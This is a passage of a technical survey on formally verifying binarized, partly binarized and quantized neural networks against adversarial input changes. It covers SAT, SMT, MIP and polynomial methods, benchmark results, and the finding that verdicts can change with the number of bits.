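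BinMask did not speed up verification of a larger MNIST network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, even though it again spread the zeros more evenly. Queries took a mean of 2,522 seconds with ternary weights and 2,595 with BinMask, and about 70% timed out with either method. Jia and Rinard attribute this to the neurons' bounds, which averaged 115 with ternary weights and 119 with BinMask.

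### Lowering the bounds

Jia and Rinard write a neuron as v ⇔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ b), which is true when *at most* b literals are true. It is the same kind of constraint as before, since one can always count the negated literals instead. They add a penalty to the training objective for every neuron whose bound exceeds a limit τ:

η · max(b − τ, 0)

They set τ to 5, and η controls the strength of the penalty.

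A low bound helps because the solver can set the output v to false as soon as b + 1 literals are true. For a neuron with 20 literals, that takes 11 true literals with b = 10 but only four with b = 3. The clause that records the reason is also shorter. Proving that v is true becomes harder, because 17 literals must be false instead of 10, but v is rarely true when b is low. If each literal were true with probability 1/2, independently of the others, v would be true 59% of the time with b = 10 and 0.13% of the time with b = 3, so a low bound makes the neuron much more predictable.

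The next table shows the effect on the larger architecture. All these networks use BinMask, and their training included attacks that changed pixels by up to 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and by up to 8 of 255 levels on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | η | Mean bound | Mean solving time | Accuracy | Verifiable accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.9% | not measured |
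| MNIST | 0.00001 | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.4% | not measured |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 3.2 | 0.009 s | 97.0% | 69.0% |
| MNIST | 0.0005 | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.9% | not measured |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00001 | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.8% | 19.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 2.7 | 0.009 s | 38.8% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.2% | 20.1% |

On MNIST, the strongest penalty made solving almost 500,000 times faster and reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by nearly 19 points. Going beyond the weakest penalty there seems mostly not worthwhile, because the weakest already cut solving time to 0.010 seconds, and the strongest lowered accuracy by another 5.6 points while raising verifiable accuracy by less than one point.

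A few neurons with high bounds can make a network hard to verify. Jia and Rinard also tried the penalty with ternary weights on the larger MNIST architecture, without attacks in training. The average bound was 4.3, close to the 3.8 with BinMask, but the highest was 146, compared with 22. The mean solving time was 886 seconds with ternary weights and 0.66 seconds with BinMask.

These training methods also speed up other solvers. On the small CIFAR-10 network, replacing ternary weights with BinMask cut ordinary MiniSat's mean time from 327 seconds to 4, and Z3's from 412 seconds to 0.6. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, MiniSat ran out of memory and Z3 always hit the one-hour limit without the penalty, but both took less than a second with it.

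### Training against attacks

Fast verification is of little use if it usually shows that the network is not robust. The standard way to make a network robust is to train it on attacked images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) produces these by changing an image in small steps that increase the network's error, while keeping the image within the permitted region. PGD needs gradients, but the sign function in a binarized network has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

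Training methods for binarized networks use a substitute gradient. If r is the input of the sign function and g the gradient at its output, the usual rule passes g back unchanged when |r| ≤ 1 and passes back 0 otherwise. Networks trained this way resisted PGD well, but the exact verifier found counterexamples for many images on which PGD had failed. PGD was weak because it had poor gradients.

Jia and Rinard replaced the rule with adaptive gradient cancelling, which passes back

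(1 − tanh²(αr)) · g

For r = 2, the usual rule blocks the gradient completely. The new rule lets 7% of it through with α = 1 and 31% with α = 0.6. The training procedure picks the α that makes PGD succeed most often. In the last ten epochs, MiniSatCS also supplies attacked images when PGD finds none. The results are for the larger CIFAR-10 architecture and changes of up to 8 levels.

| Gradient rule | Accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Verifiable accuracy |
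|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.1% |
| tanh, α = 1 | 38.8% | 25.0% | 14.7% |
| Adaptive α | 35.2% | 24.7% | 20.1% |
| Adaptive α, with verifier's images | 35.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

Adaptive α almost doubles verifiable accuracy compared with the usual rule, but accuracy under PGD differs by only two points. The improvement would have been hard to detect without an exact verifier.

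### Against real-valued networks of the same shape

Jia and Rinard call their complete system EEV. They compare it with results that Kai Xiao and colleagues published in 2019 for real-valued networks of the same architectures, also trained to be easy to verify. Each query had a solving limit of 120 seconds, and the times include building the formula.

| Dataset, permitted change | Network | Verifiable accuracy, binarized | Verifiable accuracy, real-valued | Accuracy, binarized | Accuracy, real-valued | Time, binarized | Time, real-valued |
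|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 89.3% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 98.7% | 0.02 s | 5 s |
| MNIST, 0.1 | large | 91.7% | 95.6% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 0.11 s | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 66.4% | 80.7% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 0.01 s | 7 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | large | 77.6% | 59.6% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 0.12 s | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | small | 26.1% | 45.9% | 46.6% | 61.1% | 0.03 s | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 30.5% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 61.4% | 0.18 s | 366 s |
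| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 18.9% | 20.3% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 0.03 s | 61 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | large | 22.6% | 19.8% | 35.0% | 42.8% | 0.18 s | 422 s |

EEV was 338 to 2,441 times faster. Jia and Rinard describe the verifiable accuracy as comparable in most cases. This is generous, because the binarized networks had lower verifiable accuracy in six of the eight settings, by almost 20 percentage points in one, and lower ordinary accuracy in all eight. In the two settings where their verifiable accuracy was higher, the real-valued verifier timed out on 24.1% and 5.4% of the images. If it had proved robustness for all of these, the real-valued networks would have had the higher verifiable accuracy there too, at 83.7% and 25.2%.

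Most of the time spent verifying real-valued networks went into building the formula. For the large MNIST network with input changes of up to 0.1, building the formula took 156.7 seconds and solving it took 0.3 seconds. EEV's formulas are quicker to build because they need only one pass over the weights and don't require computing bounds for each image.

The binarized networks also have coarser input. EEV rounds each MNIST pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.61, which leaves three grey levels. A black pixel lightened by 0.3 rounds back to black, so no permitted change can affect the background of a digit. This is a legitimate way to make a network robust, since the rounding is part of the network, but it works well on MNIST because the images are mostly black and white. CIFAR-10 pixels keep 17 levels.

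The 2019 baseline predates α-β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2021 neural network verification competition. Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues report in *Truth Table Net* (2024) that, across seven competition benchmarks, α-β-CROWN averaged 96 seconds per query on MNIST networks, with 13% time-outs, and 175 seconds on CIFAR-10 networks, with 27% time-outs. These networks differ from those in the table, so the figures do not show how much of EEV's advantage would remain today. They suggest that exact verification of real-valued networks was still often slow two years after the baseline.

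### Networks built from truth tables

Benamira and colleagues compare these times with those of their own architecture, TTnet, whose filters are small enough to write out as truth tables. Each filter, or set of convolutional weights, takes bits as input and outputs a single bit, but its weights and intermediate values can be any real numbers.

Benamira, Peyrin and Hooi (2022) introduced the idea in an earlier paper, *Truth-Table Net*, with a filter that has the weights 10, −1, 3 and −5 and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is positive. If x₀ is 1, the sum is at least 10 − 1 − 5 = 4, so the output is 1 whatever the other inputs are. If x₀ is 0, the sum is positive only when x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0. The filter is therefore

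v ⇔ (x₀ ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₃))

The input x₁ no longer appears because its weight is too small to change any output. Four clauses express this filter without a counter or auxiliary variables.

Writing out the table takes 2ⁿ evaluations for n inputs, so n has to stay small. A filter that covers a 2 × 2 patch of 32 channels would have 128 inputs. TTnet divides the channels into 16 groups and gives each filter one group, which leaves 8 inputs and 256 rows. To compensate for the small number of inputs, each filter contains two convolutions with a ReLU between them. This makes it more expressive than a single neuron without adding rows to the table. For up to 12 inputs, a standard algorithm finds the smallest equivalent formula. The deployed program can look up the outputs in the tables, in which case rounding errors inside a filter cannot make the program's results differ from the formula's.

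The version built for verification has tables with nine inputs, and its last layer uses one-bit weights. It rounds the input pixels the same way EEV does.

| Dataset, permitted change | Verifiable accuracy, TTnet | Verifiable accuracy, EEV | Time, TTnet | Time, EEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.1% | 91.7% | 0.012 s | 0.112 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 66.2% | 77.6% | 0.065 s | 0.118 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 32.3% | 30.5% | 0.060 s | 0.175 s |
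| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 21.1% | 22.6% | 0.040 s | 0.178 s |

TTnet does better for small changes and worse for large ones. For MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, it comes within half a point of the best real-valued network from 2019. The 2022 paper gave 86.2% for MNIST with changes of up to 0.3, which would have beaten every network in both tables, but the 2024 paper gives 66.2%.

TTnet does not need a specialized solver. On MNIST with the larger changes, the fastest of nine SAT solvers took 0.0008 seconds and the slowest 0.0033.

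In 2022, Benamira and colleagues also trained a binarized network in TTnet's layout to see what the real-valued weights contribute. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2 levels, TTnet had a verifiable accuracy of 33.0% and took 0.78 seconds to verify, while the binarized version had 28.4% and took 0.008 seconds. The real-valued weights made the network more robust but about a hundred times slower to verify.

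TTnet's best accuracies, 41.6% on ImageNet and 89.1% on CIFAR-10, come from networks that nobody verified. Both networks begin with a floating-point convolution, and the CIFAR-10 one uses tables with 24 inputs. The verified CIFAR-10 networks had accuracies of 49% and 31%.

### Networks of logic gates

Logic-gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, have no weights after training. Each node is a gate that computes one of the 16 possible Boolean functions of two inputs. The wiring is random and stays fixed. During training, each node is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, which makes the network differentiable. Afterwards, each node becomes a single gate. The last layer has a block of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose block outputs the most ones.

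A gate needs at most four clauses, so a network with three layers of 300 gates needs at most 3,600, apart from the comparison of the scores. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* to ask a harder question than local robustness. They call a network globally robust if, for *all* pairs of inputs x and x′,

x and x′ are similar, and confidence(x) > κ ⇒ x and x′ get the same class

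The confidence is the winning class's share of all the ones in the last layer. For example, if two classes have 90 and 30 ones, the confidence is 0.75. Without the threshold κ, the property would almost always fail, since any network that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary. For global fairness, x and x′ describe people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity. The formula contains two copies of the network, and the SAT solver Kissat searches for a pair that violates the property. A binary search then finds the lowest κ for which no such pair exists.

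Kresse and colleagues tested networks with 50 to 300 gates per layer on five tabular datasets, each with 7 to 16 features, about income, credit, law school and criminal justice. The fairness search for gender and ethnicity finished within eight hours for every network on four of the datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, which has the most features, it generally failed for networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

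Counting was again the hardest part. On an income dataset, enlarging the last layer from 150 to 300 gates increased the time substantially, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect. The larger last layer also improved accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4%.

Some of the guarantees are vacuous, because no input on the income dataset reached the confidence at which the network became robust when the numerical features could change by four or five steps. Kresse and colleagues checked that at least one input attains each of the fairness thresholds for ethnicity and gender, so those guarantees do cover some inputs. For comparison, they cite a 2023 verifier that found only counterexamples and time-outs for real-valued networks of similar accuracy on two of these datasets. That verifier used no confidence threshold, however, so it tested a stricter property.

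### Is the verified network just a weaker one?

An obvious objection to all these methods is that they make networks easier to verify by making them worse. A network that gives every image the same label, for example, is perfectly robust and trivial to verify. One reviewer of Jia and Rinard's paper noted that the binarized networks were sometimes much less accurate than real-valued ones, and another doubted that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's would scale.

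Verifiable accuracy guards against that extreme, since the constant network would score only 10% on CIFAR-10. The bound penalty improved this measure as well as speeding up verification. Without the penalty, the CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 53.9%, but MiniSatCS could not prove robustness for any of 40 sampled images. With it, verifiable accuracy was around 20% on the full test set.

Much of the accuracy is also lost to training for robustness, which makes real-valued networks less accurate too. When the larger CIFAR-10 architecture was trained without attacks, the penalty lowered its accuracy from 67.5% to 63.2%. Training against changes of up to 8 levels lowered it to about 35%, but the real-valued network trained for the same changes reached only 42.8%. The objection is stronger for changes of up to 2 levels, where the real-valued network kept 61.4% and the binarized one 47.4%. Binarized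 networks trained only for accuracy had reached about 90% on CIFAR-10 in 2016, so the networks with proofs are far less accurate than binarized networks can be.

The same reviewer suggested using the saved time to verify larger binarized networks. Moving from the small to the large architecture raised verifiable accuracy in all four settings, by 2 to 11 points, and the average solving time stayed below 0.01 seconds. Jia and Rinard also combined their small and large MNIST networks into one system that gives no answer when the two predict different classes. An attack then has to push both networks to the same wrong class. With changes of up to 0.3, this was possible for 17.2% of the images, compared with 22.4% for the large network alone, and exact verification took 0.003 seconds per image. Accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.3% because the system sometimes gives no answer on ordinary images too.

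## 2020–2024: Networks that mix binary and real-valued parts

Most of the methods so far rely on a binarized neuron's output depending only on how many inputs match their weights. This no longer holds with real-valued factors. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when 0.8x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ ≥ 0, where each input is −1 or 1. The sum is 0.8 if x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is −1, but −0.2 if x₂ and x₃ are 1 and x₁ is −1. Two inputs are 1 in both cases, so the count does not determine the output. An input that can take any value in an interval also has no literal to count.

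Many practical binarized networks keep some real-valued parts. XNOR-Net has real-valued scale factors, and other designs feed unbinarized pixels into the first layer or have real-valued weights in the last. In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) found that binarizing the input drastically lowered accuracy on traffic signs. Their largest network has 1,772,896 binary parameters and only 2,368 real-valued ones, but its batch normalization layers pass real numbers from block to block.

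### Adding the sign function to a simplex-based solver

Amir, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks*, presented what they believe was the first method for verifying partially binarized networks. They extended Marabou, an open-source SMT solver that builds on Reluplex. Marabou gives every neuron a real-valued variable and divides the constraints into linear ones, such as weighted sums, batch normalization and bounds on variables, and piecewise linear ones, such as ReLU and other activation functions, which consist of several linear cases.

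The solver keeps a current value for every variable. It first repairs violated linear constraints with a variant of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. It then repairs violated activation functions, which may upset the linear constraints again, and repeats. For the sign function, Amir and colleagues add a constraint f = sign(b) with three rules:

- If f has the wrong value, set it to 1 when b ≥ 0 and to −1 when b < 0.
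- If the known bounds imply b ≥ 0 or f > −1, replace the constraint by b ≥ 0 and f = 1. If they imply b < 0 or f < 1, replace it by b < 0 and f = −1.
- If repairs do not converge, split the query into two cases, one with b ≥ 0 and f = 1 and the other with b ≤ −ε and f = −1, where ε is a small positive constant.

In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The network computes b = 0.5(x₁ − x₂ + 1), f = sign(b) and y = 2f, and the query is whether y can be at most 5. The solver starts with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, b = 1, f = −1 and y = −2, which satisfies all the linear constraints but not the sign constraint. It changes f to 1, which violates y = 2f, and then changes y to 2. Every constraint now holds, so y can be at most 5. If the query were whether y can be at most 0, the bounds alone would show that it cannot, because b is at least 0.5, so f must be 1 and y must be 2.

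The method always reaches an answer, because splitting on every sign constraint would eventually leave only linear programs, though there can be exponentially many. Amir and colleagues call the method sound and complete if ε is small enough. The two cases leave out values of b between −ε and 0, so the solver would miss a counterexample in that gap. A small enough ε always exists, because there are finitely many sign patterns and each possible pattern has a point where every negative b is strictly below zero. But the solver does not compute this ε. Fully binarized networks avoid the problem because their sums are integers.

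### Narrowing the search before splitting

Each split can double the work, so most of the paper's optimizations are meant to avoid splits or choose them well. The simplest merges consecutive linear layers, such as a weighted sum and the batch normalization that follows it, into one matrix.

Another optimization computes tighter bounds with a linear relaxation. If b lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the possible values of f fit inside a trapezoid:

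−1 ≤ f ≤ 1, f ≥ 2b/u − 1, f ≤ 1 − 2b/l

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with an input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = sign(3x + 1) + sign(−4x + 2)

Treating the two signs separately gives only y ≥ −2. The linear program accounts for both signs depending on the same x and gives y ≥ −8/9. Since y can only be −2, 0 or 2, this proves y ≥ 0.

This needs two linear programs for every neuron, so Marabou does it only once, before the search. During the search it uses symbolic bounds, which take less computation and express each neuron's bounds as formulas in the network's inputs. In the example, the lower bounds of the two signs are 1.5x − 0.5 and −4x/3 − 1/3. Their sum is x/6 − 5/6, which is at least −1. This bound is slightly weaker than −8/9 but still excludes −2.

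When Marabou has to split, it compares the first five undecided neurons, starting from the input, and splits on the one whose range is most balanced around zero. For a range from l to u, it measures balance with the polarity (u + l)/(u − l), which is 0 for a range from −10 to 10 and about −0.82 for a range from −10 to 1. Splitting the second range would produce one easy case and one almost as hard as the original. Several processors work on the cases in parallel, and Marabou further splits any case that exceeds its time limit.

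### What Marabou verified

The first test network classified MNIST digits with 90% accuracy. It had four blocks of 50 neurons and two of 10, with no sign function in the first block. With eight processor cores and 5,000 seconds per query, Marabou solved 458 of 500 robustness queries. It solved 436 without merging layers, and 218 when it split the input ranges instead of the signs. The two methods for tightening bounds slightly reduced the total, although they helped on many individual queries. Half of the queries allowed pixel changes of 1 to 15. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these queries covered every possible image and did not really test local robustness.

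The second network was a small XNOR-Net that classified pictures of clothing with 71% accuracy. It had two convolutional layers with three and two filters, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small patch) and a real-valued final layer. Amir and colleagues ran 50 queries for each of six sizes of change, with a limit of 7,200 seconds. The table shows three of these sizes and the totals.

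| Permitted change | Proved robust | Mean time | Counterexample found | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23 | 5 s | 15 | 909 s | 12 |
| 0.15 | 29 | 5 s | 9 | 1,113 s | 12 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 27 s | 7 | 1,551 s | 23 |
| All 300 queries | 138 | 9 s | 65 | 1,318 s | 97 |

The paper reports the first formal verification of an XNOR-Net that the researchers knew of. The proofs were quick, probably because the bounds determined most of the signs, but finding counterexamples took over 20 minutes on average. The paper leaves a comparison with SAT-based solvers to future work.

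### Running several solvers side by side

*Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska, 2021) presents a program that translates a query for a SAT solver, an SMT solver and a mixed-integer solver, runs the three in parallel and takes the first answer.

The tool allows real numbers in only one place, a batch normalization step that turns each grey pixel into a bit. The original pixel x is a constant in a robustness query, so the condition on the changed pixel x + τ reduces to τ ≥ B or τ ≤ B for an integer B. The tool bit-blasts this comparison and encodes every later neuron as a cardinality constraint, as before. Any of the solvers can therefore give a complete answer, but the tool does not cover networks with real-valued layers after this step.

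The best combination was Z3 with MiniCARD, a 2012 SAT solver that handles cardinality constraints natively. On an MNIST network with the same layer sizes as the 2017 network, the pair solved 195, 198 and 200 of 200 queries for changes of up to 1, 3 and 5 grey levels, respectively. The mean times were 27, 10 and 9 seconds on a two-core processor, with a 300-second limit. A network with five blocks instead of four was only slightly harder. Adding the commercial mixed-integer solver Gurobi mostly reduced the number of solved queries, probably because three solvers had to share two cores.

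Kovásznai and colleagues also tested equivalence by flipping a few weights in the last layer and checking whether the network's answers ever change. With two flipped weights, the pair solved 19 of 20 queries in 92 seconds on average. With five, it solved all 20 in 65 seconds.

### A mixed-integer program for every layer type

The 2017 integer program had removed all real-valued variables. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, kept them so that binary and real-valued layers could appear in the same program. They encode the sign function with the same trick as the first mixed-integer formulation of 2017, using a 0/1 variable β and, instead of the constant M, bounds l and u on the input b:

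f = 1 − 2β and lβ ≤ b ≤ u(1 − β)

For y = max(x₁, …, xₘ), the program requires y to be at least as large as every xᵢ and uses one 0/1 variable per input to select an xᵢ that y cannot exceed. ReLU needs one such variable.

The sign encoding allows both outputs when b is exactly 0, whereas the network outputs 1. This cannot rule out a real counterexample, but it can produce a false one, which running the network would expose. Lazarus and Kochenderfer describe the procedure as complete, which is true except in this case.

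On MNIST with changes of up to 0.1, verification took 0.22 seconds per query for their binarized network and 5.5 seconds for a real-valued one. Verifiable accuracy was 88.2% for the binarized network and 94.3% for the real-valued one. With changes of up to 0.3, the times were 0.19 and 7.1 seconds, and the verifiable accuracies were 61.8% and 80.7%. As in the 2017 experiments, the binarized network received only black and white pixels.

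They also trained binarized versions of an ACAS-Xu controller and checked part of one safety property. They report that verification was about 20 times faster than for the real-valued controller, which took 41 seconds. That figure is consistent with the result for a binarized network with full-precision inputs, which took 2.4 seconds but violated the property. The binarized network that satisfied the property used 8-bit inputs and took 5.7 seconds, so the speed-up for a proof was about sevenfold.

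### Bounds from polynomials

Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, gave up completeness to get better bounds without branching. They describe a neuron with output y, weighted sum S and bias b by polynomials:

y² = 1 and y(S + b) ≥ 0

The first condition makes y either −1 or 1, and the second gives it the right sign. The method then looks for a lower bound λ on the correct class's score minus a wrong class's score. If λ is positive, no permitted change can produce that wrong class.

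To prove the bound, the method writes the difference in scores minus λ as a sum of squares plus non-negative multiples of the constraints, an expression that can never be negative. It finds this expression by solving a semidefinite program, an extension of linear programming in which the unknowns form matrices. Since neurons interact only with adjacent layers, the large matrix splits into smaller ones.

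With only these constraints, the bound can be worse than that of a linear relaxation. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues fix this by splitting the sign condition in two and adding constraints that are always true. For a neuron with n inputs of −1 or 1 and no zero weights, two of the resulting constraints are:

(y − 1)(S + b) ≥ 0 and (y + 1)(n − S) ≥ 0

The second holds because S cannot exceed n. When the two are added, the product yS cancels, which leaves

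y ≥ 2(S + b)/(n + b) − 1

This is an edge of Marabou's trapezoid, since n + b is the largest possible value of S + b. The new bound is therefore at least as tight as the linear one.

The experiments used the first 100 MNIST test images and a network with two layers of 500 neurons, in which about a third of the weights were zero. The table compares how many images a linear relaxation, the semidefinite program and Gurobi each proved robust, with Gurobi limited to 600 seconds per query.

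| Permitted change, grey levels | Linear | Semidefinite | Gurobi | Mean time, semidefinite | Mean time, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 11 s | 252 s |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 38 s | 428 s |

The semidefinite program proved robustness in far more cases than the linear relaxation but always in fewer than Gurobi. Its running time is more predictable than Gurobi's. With changes of up to 1.25 levels, it proved robustness for 11 images. Gurobi was faster on six of them, but it needed 553 seconds for one that the semidefinite program finished in 12, and it timed out on another that the semidefinite program finished in 15.

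The results for these regions also depend heavily on treating the input as continuous. 8-bit pixels cannot change by less than one grey level, so for a device that reads them, the first two rows cover only the original image. The last two rows also cover the same set of images as each other for such a device, yet the number of proofs falls from 50 to 12.

The sign function also magnifies rounding errors inside the solver. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues give the example of a sum computed as −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴, where a tiny error could flip the output from −1 to 1. They gave Gurobi a margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero, so it solved a slightly different problem. The semidefinite bound can be made rigorous by subtracting a computed limit on its rounding error.

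### The traffic-sign benchmark

Postovan and Erașcu submitted three binarized networks to the 2023 neural network verification competition. The networks recognize 43 German traffic signs in colour images. Two of them have real-valued batch normalization and accuracies of 96.5% and 95.3%. The third has only binary parameters and reaches 81.5%, though its input images are also smaller. The benchmark has 45 robustness queries, each with a time limit of 480 seconds. They cover three images per network and changes of up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 grey levels. According to the competition's organizers, no tool from 2022 could have handled these networks.

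Four of the seven tools in 2023 gave answers, all of which were "not robust". Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. Postovan and Erașcu published early results that differ from those in the final report, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023).

| Tool | Accepted, early | Penalized, early | Accepted, final | Penalized, final |
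|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | 42 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Each tool's total is the same in both versions, so only the judging changed. Tools had to supply the network's output along with each counterexample, and several supplied wrong outputs or none. The organizers ignored these outputs and recomputed them with a standard program, ONNX Runtime. This probably cleared three of the tools, but all of NeuralSAT's answers then failed. Most of its verdicts must still have been right. α-β-CROWN found accepted counterexamples for 42 of the 45 queries, so at least 32 of NeuralSAT's 35 penalties concern networks that were not robust on the image in question. A footnote in the final report attributes the penalties to misread constraints in another benchmark, but the report's tables show no penalties for NeuralSAT in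 that benchmark.

The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when the organizers tightened the rules for counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. Under the new rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and a fixed version of ONNX Runtime computes the output. If the output meets its constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used to penalize a tool that claims a proof.

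Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem, because ONNX Runtime uses finite-precision arithmetic. Real-valued layers thus bring back the mismatch between verifier and device that integer thresholds avoid in fully binarized networks.

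## 2020: Evidence that a verdict depends on the number of bits

Most verifiers for real-valued networks rest on an assumption that Henzinger and colleagues write as

⟦f⟧_float32 ≈ ⟦f⟧_ℝ

The left side is the function that a 32-bit floating-point program computes for the network f, and the right side is f computed with exact real numbers. The assumption is that the difference is small enough to ignore, both in the network and in the verifier's calculations.

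A practical reason for this was that verifying floating-point code directly is extremely slow. Even in tests reported in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the program verifier ESBMC, in its basic configuration, decided only 162 of 912 tasks and ran out of time or memory on the rest. Another verifier, CBMC, got 371 right but reported violations in 121 programs that had none. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) notes that various solvers still neglect finite precision.

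Two papers from 2020, one on low-bit integers and one on floating-point numbers, prove by counterexample that verifying the real-valued model is unsound for the deployed network. They do not prove that verdicts often change in practice, which depends largely on the number of bits and on how close the network is to violating the property. The evidence also shows that quantization does not always make a network less robust.

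### A property that holds, fails and holds again

An example calculation multiplies 1/2 by 3/2, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by 3/2 again. Over the reals, the intermediate values are 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is 3/8. The property to verify is that the output exceeds 0.3.

A device with F fractional bits can store only multiples of 1/2^F. If it rounds every product down to such a multiple, the calculation goes as follows.

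| Fractional bits | Times 3/2 | Subtracted from 1 | Times 3/2 | Output above 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4, rounded to 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4, rounded to 1/2 | yes |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8, rounded to 1/4 | no |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 | yes |

With one bit, the first rounding makes the product too small, so the result of the subtraction is too large. The second rounding removes only part of the excess. With two bits, the first product is exact, so no earlier error offsets the second rounding. Three bits are enough to make every step exact.

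In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) build a small network around this calculation to show that robustness is not monotone in the number of bits. The network multiplies the result by 8, which gives 4, 2 and 3 for one, two and three fractional bits. This product is the score of one class, and the network's input is the score of the other.

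Suppose the input is 1.5 and may change by up to 1. The second class's score can then reach 2.5, which exceeds 2 but not 3 or 4, so the network is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two. For an input of 4.5 that may change by up to 2, the second class starts with the higher score. Its score can fall to 2.5, which is above 2 but below 3 and 4, so only the network with two fractional bits is robust.

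Counterexamples don't always carry over between precisions either. Lowering the input from 4.5 to 3.5 changes the predicted class with one fractional bit but not with three, although neither network is robust there.

The problem also occurs with rounding to the nearest value. The number 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three, so even a single rounded number can fall and then rise as bits are added.

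### A digit classifier at 6 to 10 bits

Giacobbe and colleagues then measured how often this happens in a trained network. They trained an MNIST classifier in floating point, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, then quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits. They used Reluplex to check robustness over the reals, and an exact encoding in bit-vector logic to check the integer versions. The queries allowed each pixel to change by one grey level for 200 test images and by two for another 100. Every method finished on 244 of the 300 images.

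The table compares the verdicts. The numbers of images follow from the published percentages.

| Bits | Accuracy | Verifiable accuracy | Robust only over the reals | Robust only in integers | Verdicts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 61 images | 8 images | 28.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 16 | 4 | 8.2% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 7 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |
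| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 1 | 1 | 0.8% |

The real-valued network was proved robust on 223 of the 244 images. The quantized network was not robust on 61 of those images at 6 bits, 7 at 8 bits and one at 10 bits.

The 6-bit figure overstates the danger of rounding. The 6-bit network misclassified 65 of the images before any perturbation, and the robustness figures appear to count these as failures. If so, at least 52 of the 61 wrong proofs concern images that the quantized network already misclassified, which an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed. At 8 bits, accuracy was within three points of the floating-point network's 94.7%, and the disagreement was much smaller. The disagreements at 9 and 10 bits are too few to estimate a rate, and the experiment did not account for rounding errors in Reluplex's calculations.

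Verifiable accuracy across the whole test set rose with the number of bits and then levelled off, but individual images did not all follow this monotone trend. Some were robust at 7 bits but had counterexamples at 9 and 10.

Even when both networks were vulnerable, counterexamples found for the real-valued network failed on the quantized one in 6% to 20% of cases. Searching the quantized network directly with a gradient-based attack worked better, though the attack missed about one in ten of the vulnerable images at 7 bits and none at 10 bits.

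Giacobbe and colleagues applied the same method to fairness. They trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores, from 0 to 100, and computed the largest difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 22 points at 6 bits, 17 at 7, 16 at 8, and 15 at 9 and 10. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so a developer who looked only at the error would not have noticed the change.

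### Whether fewer bits make a network less robust

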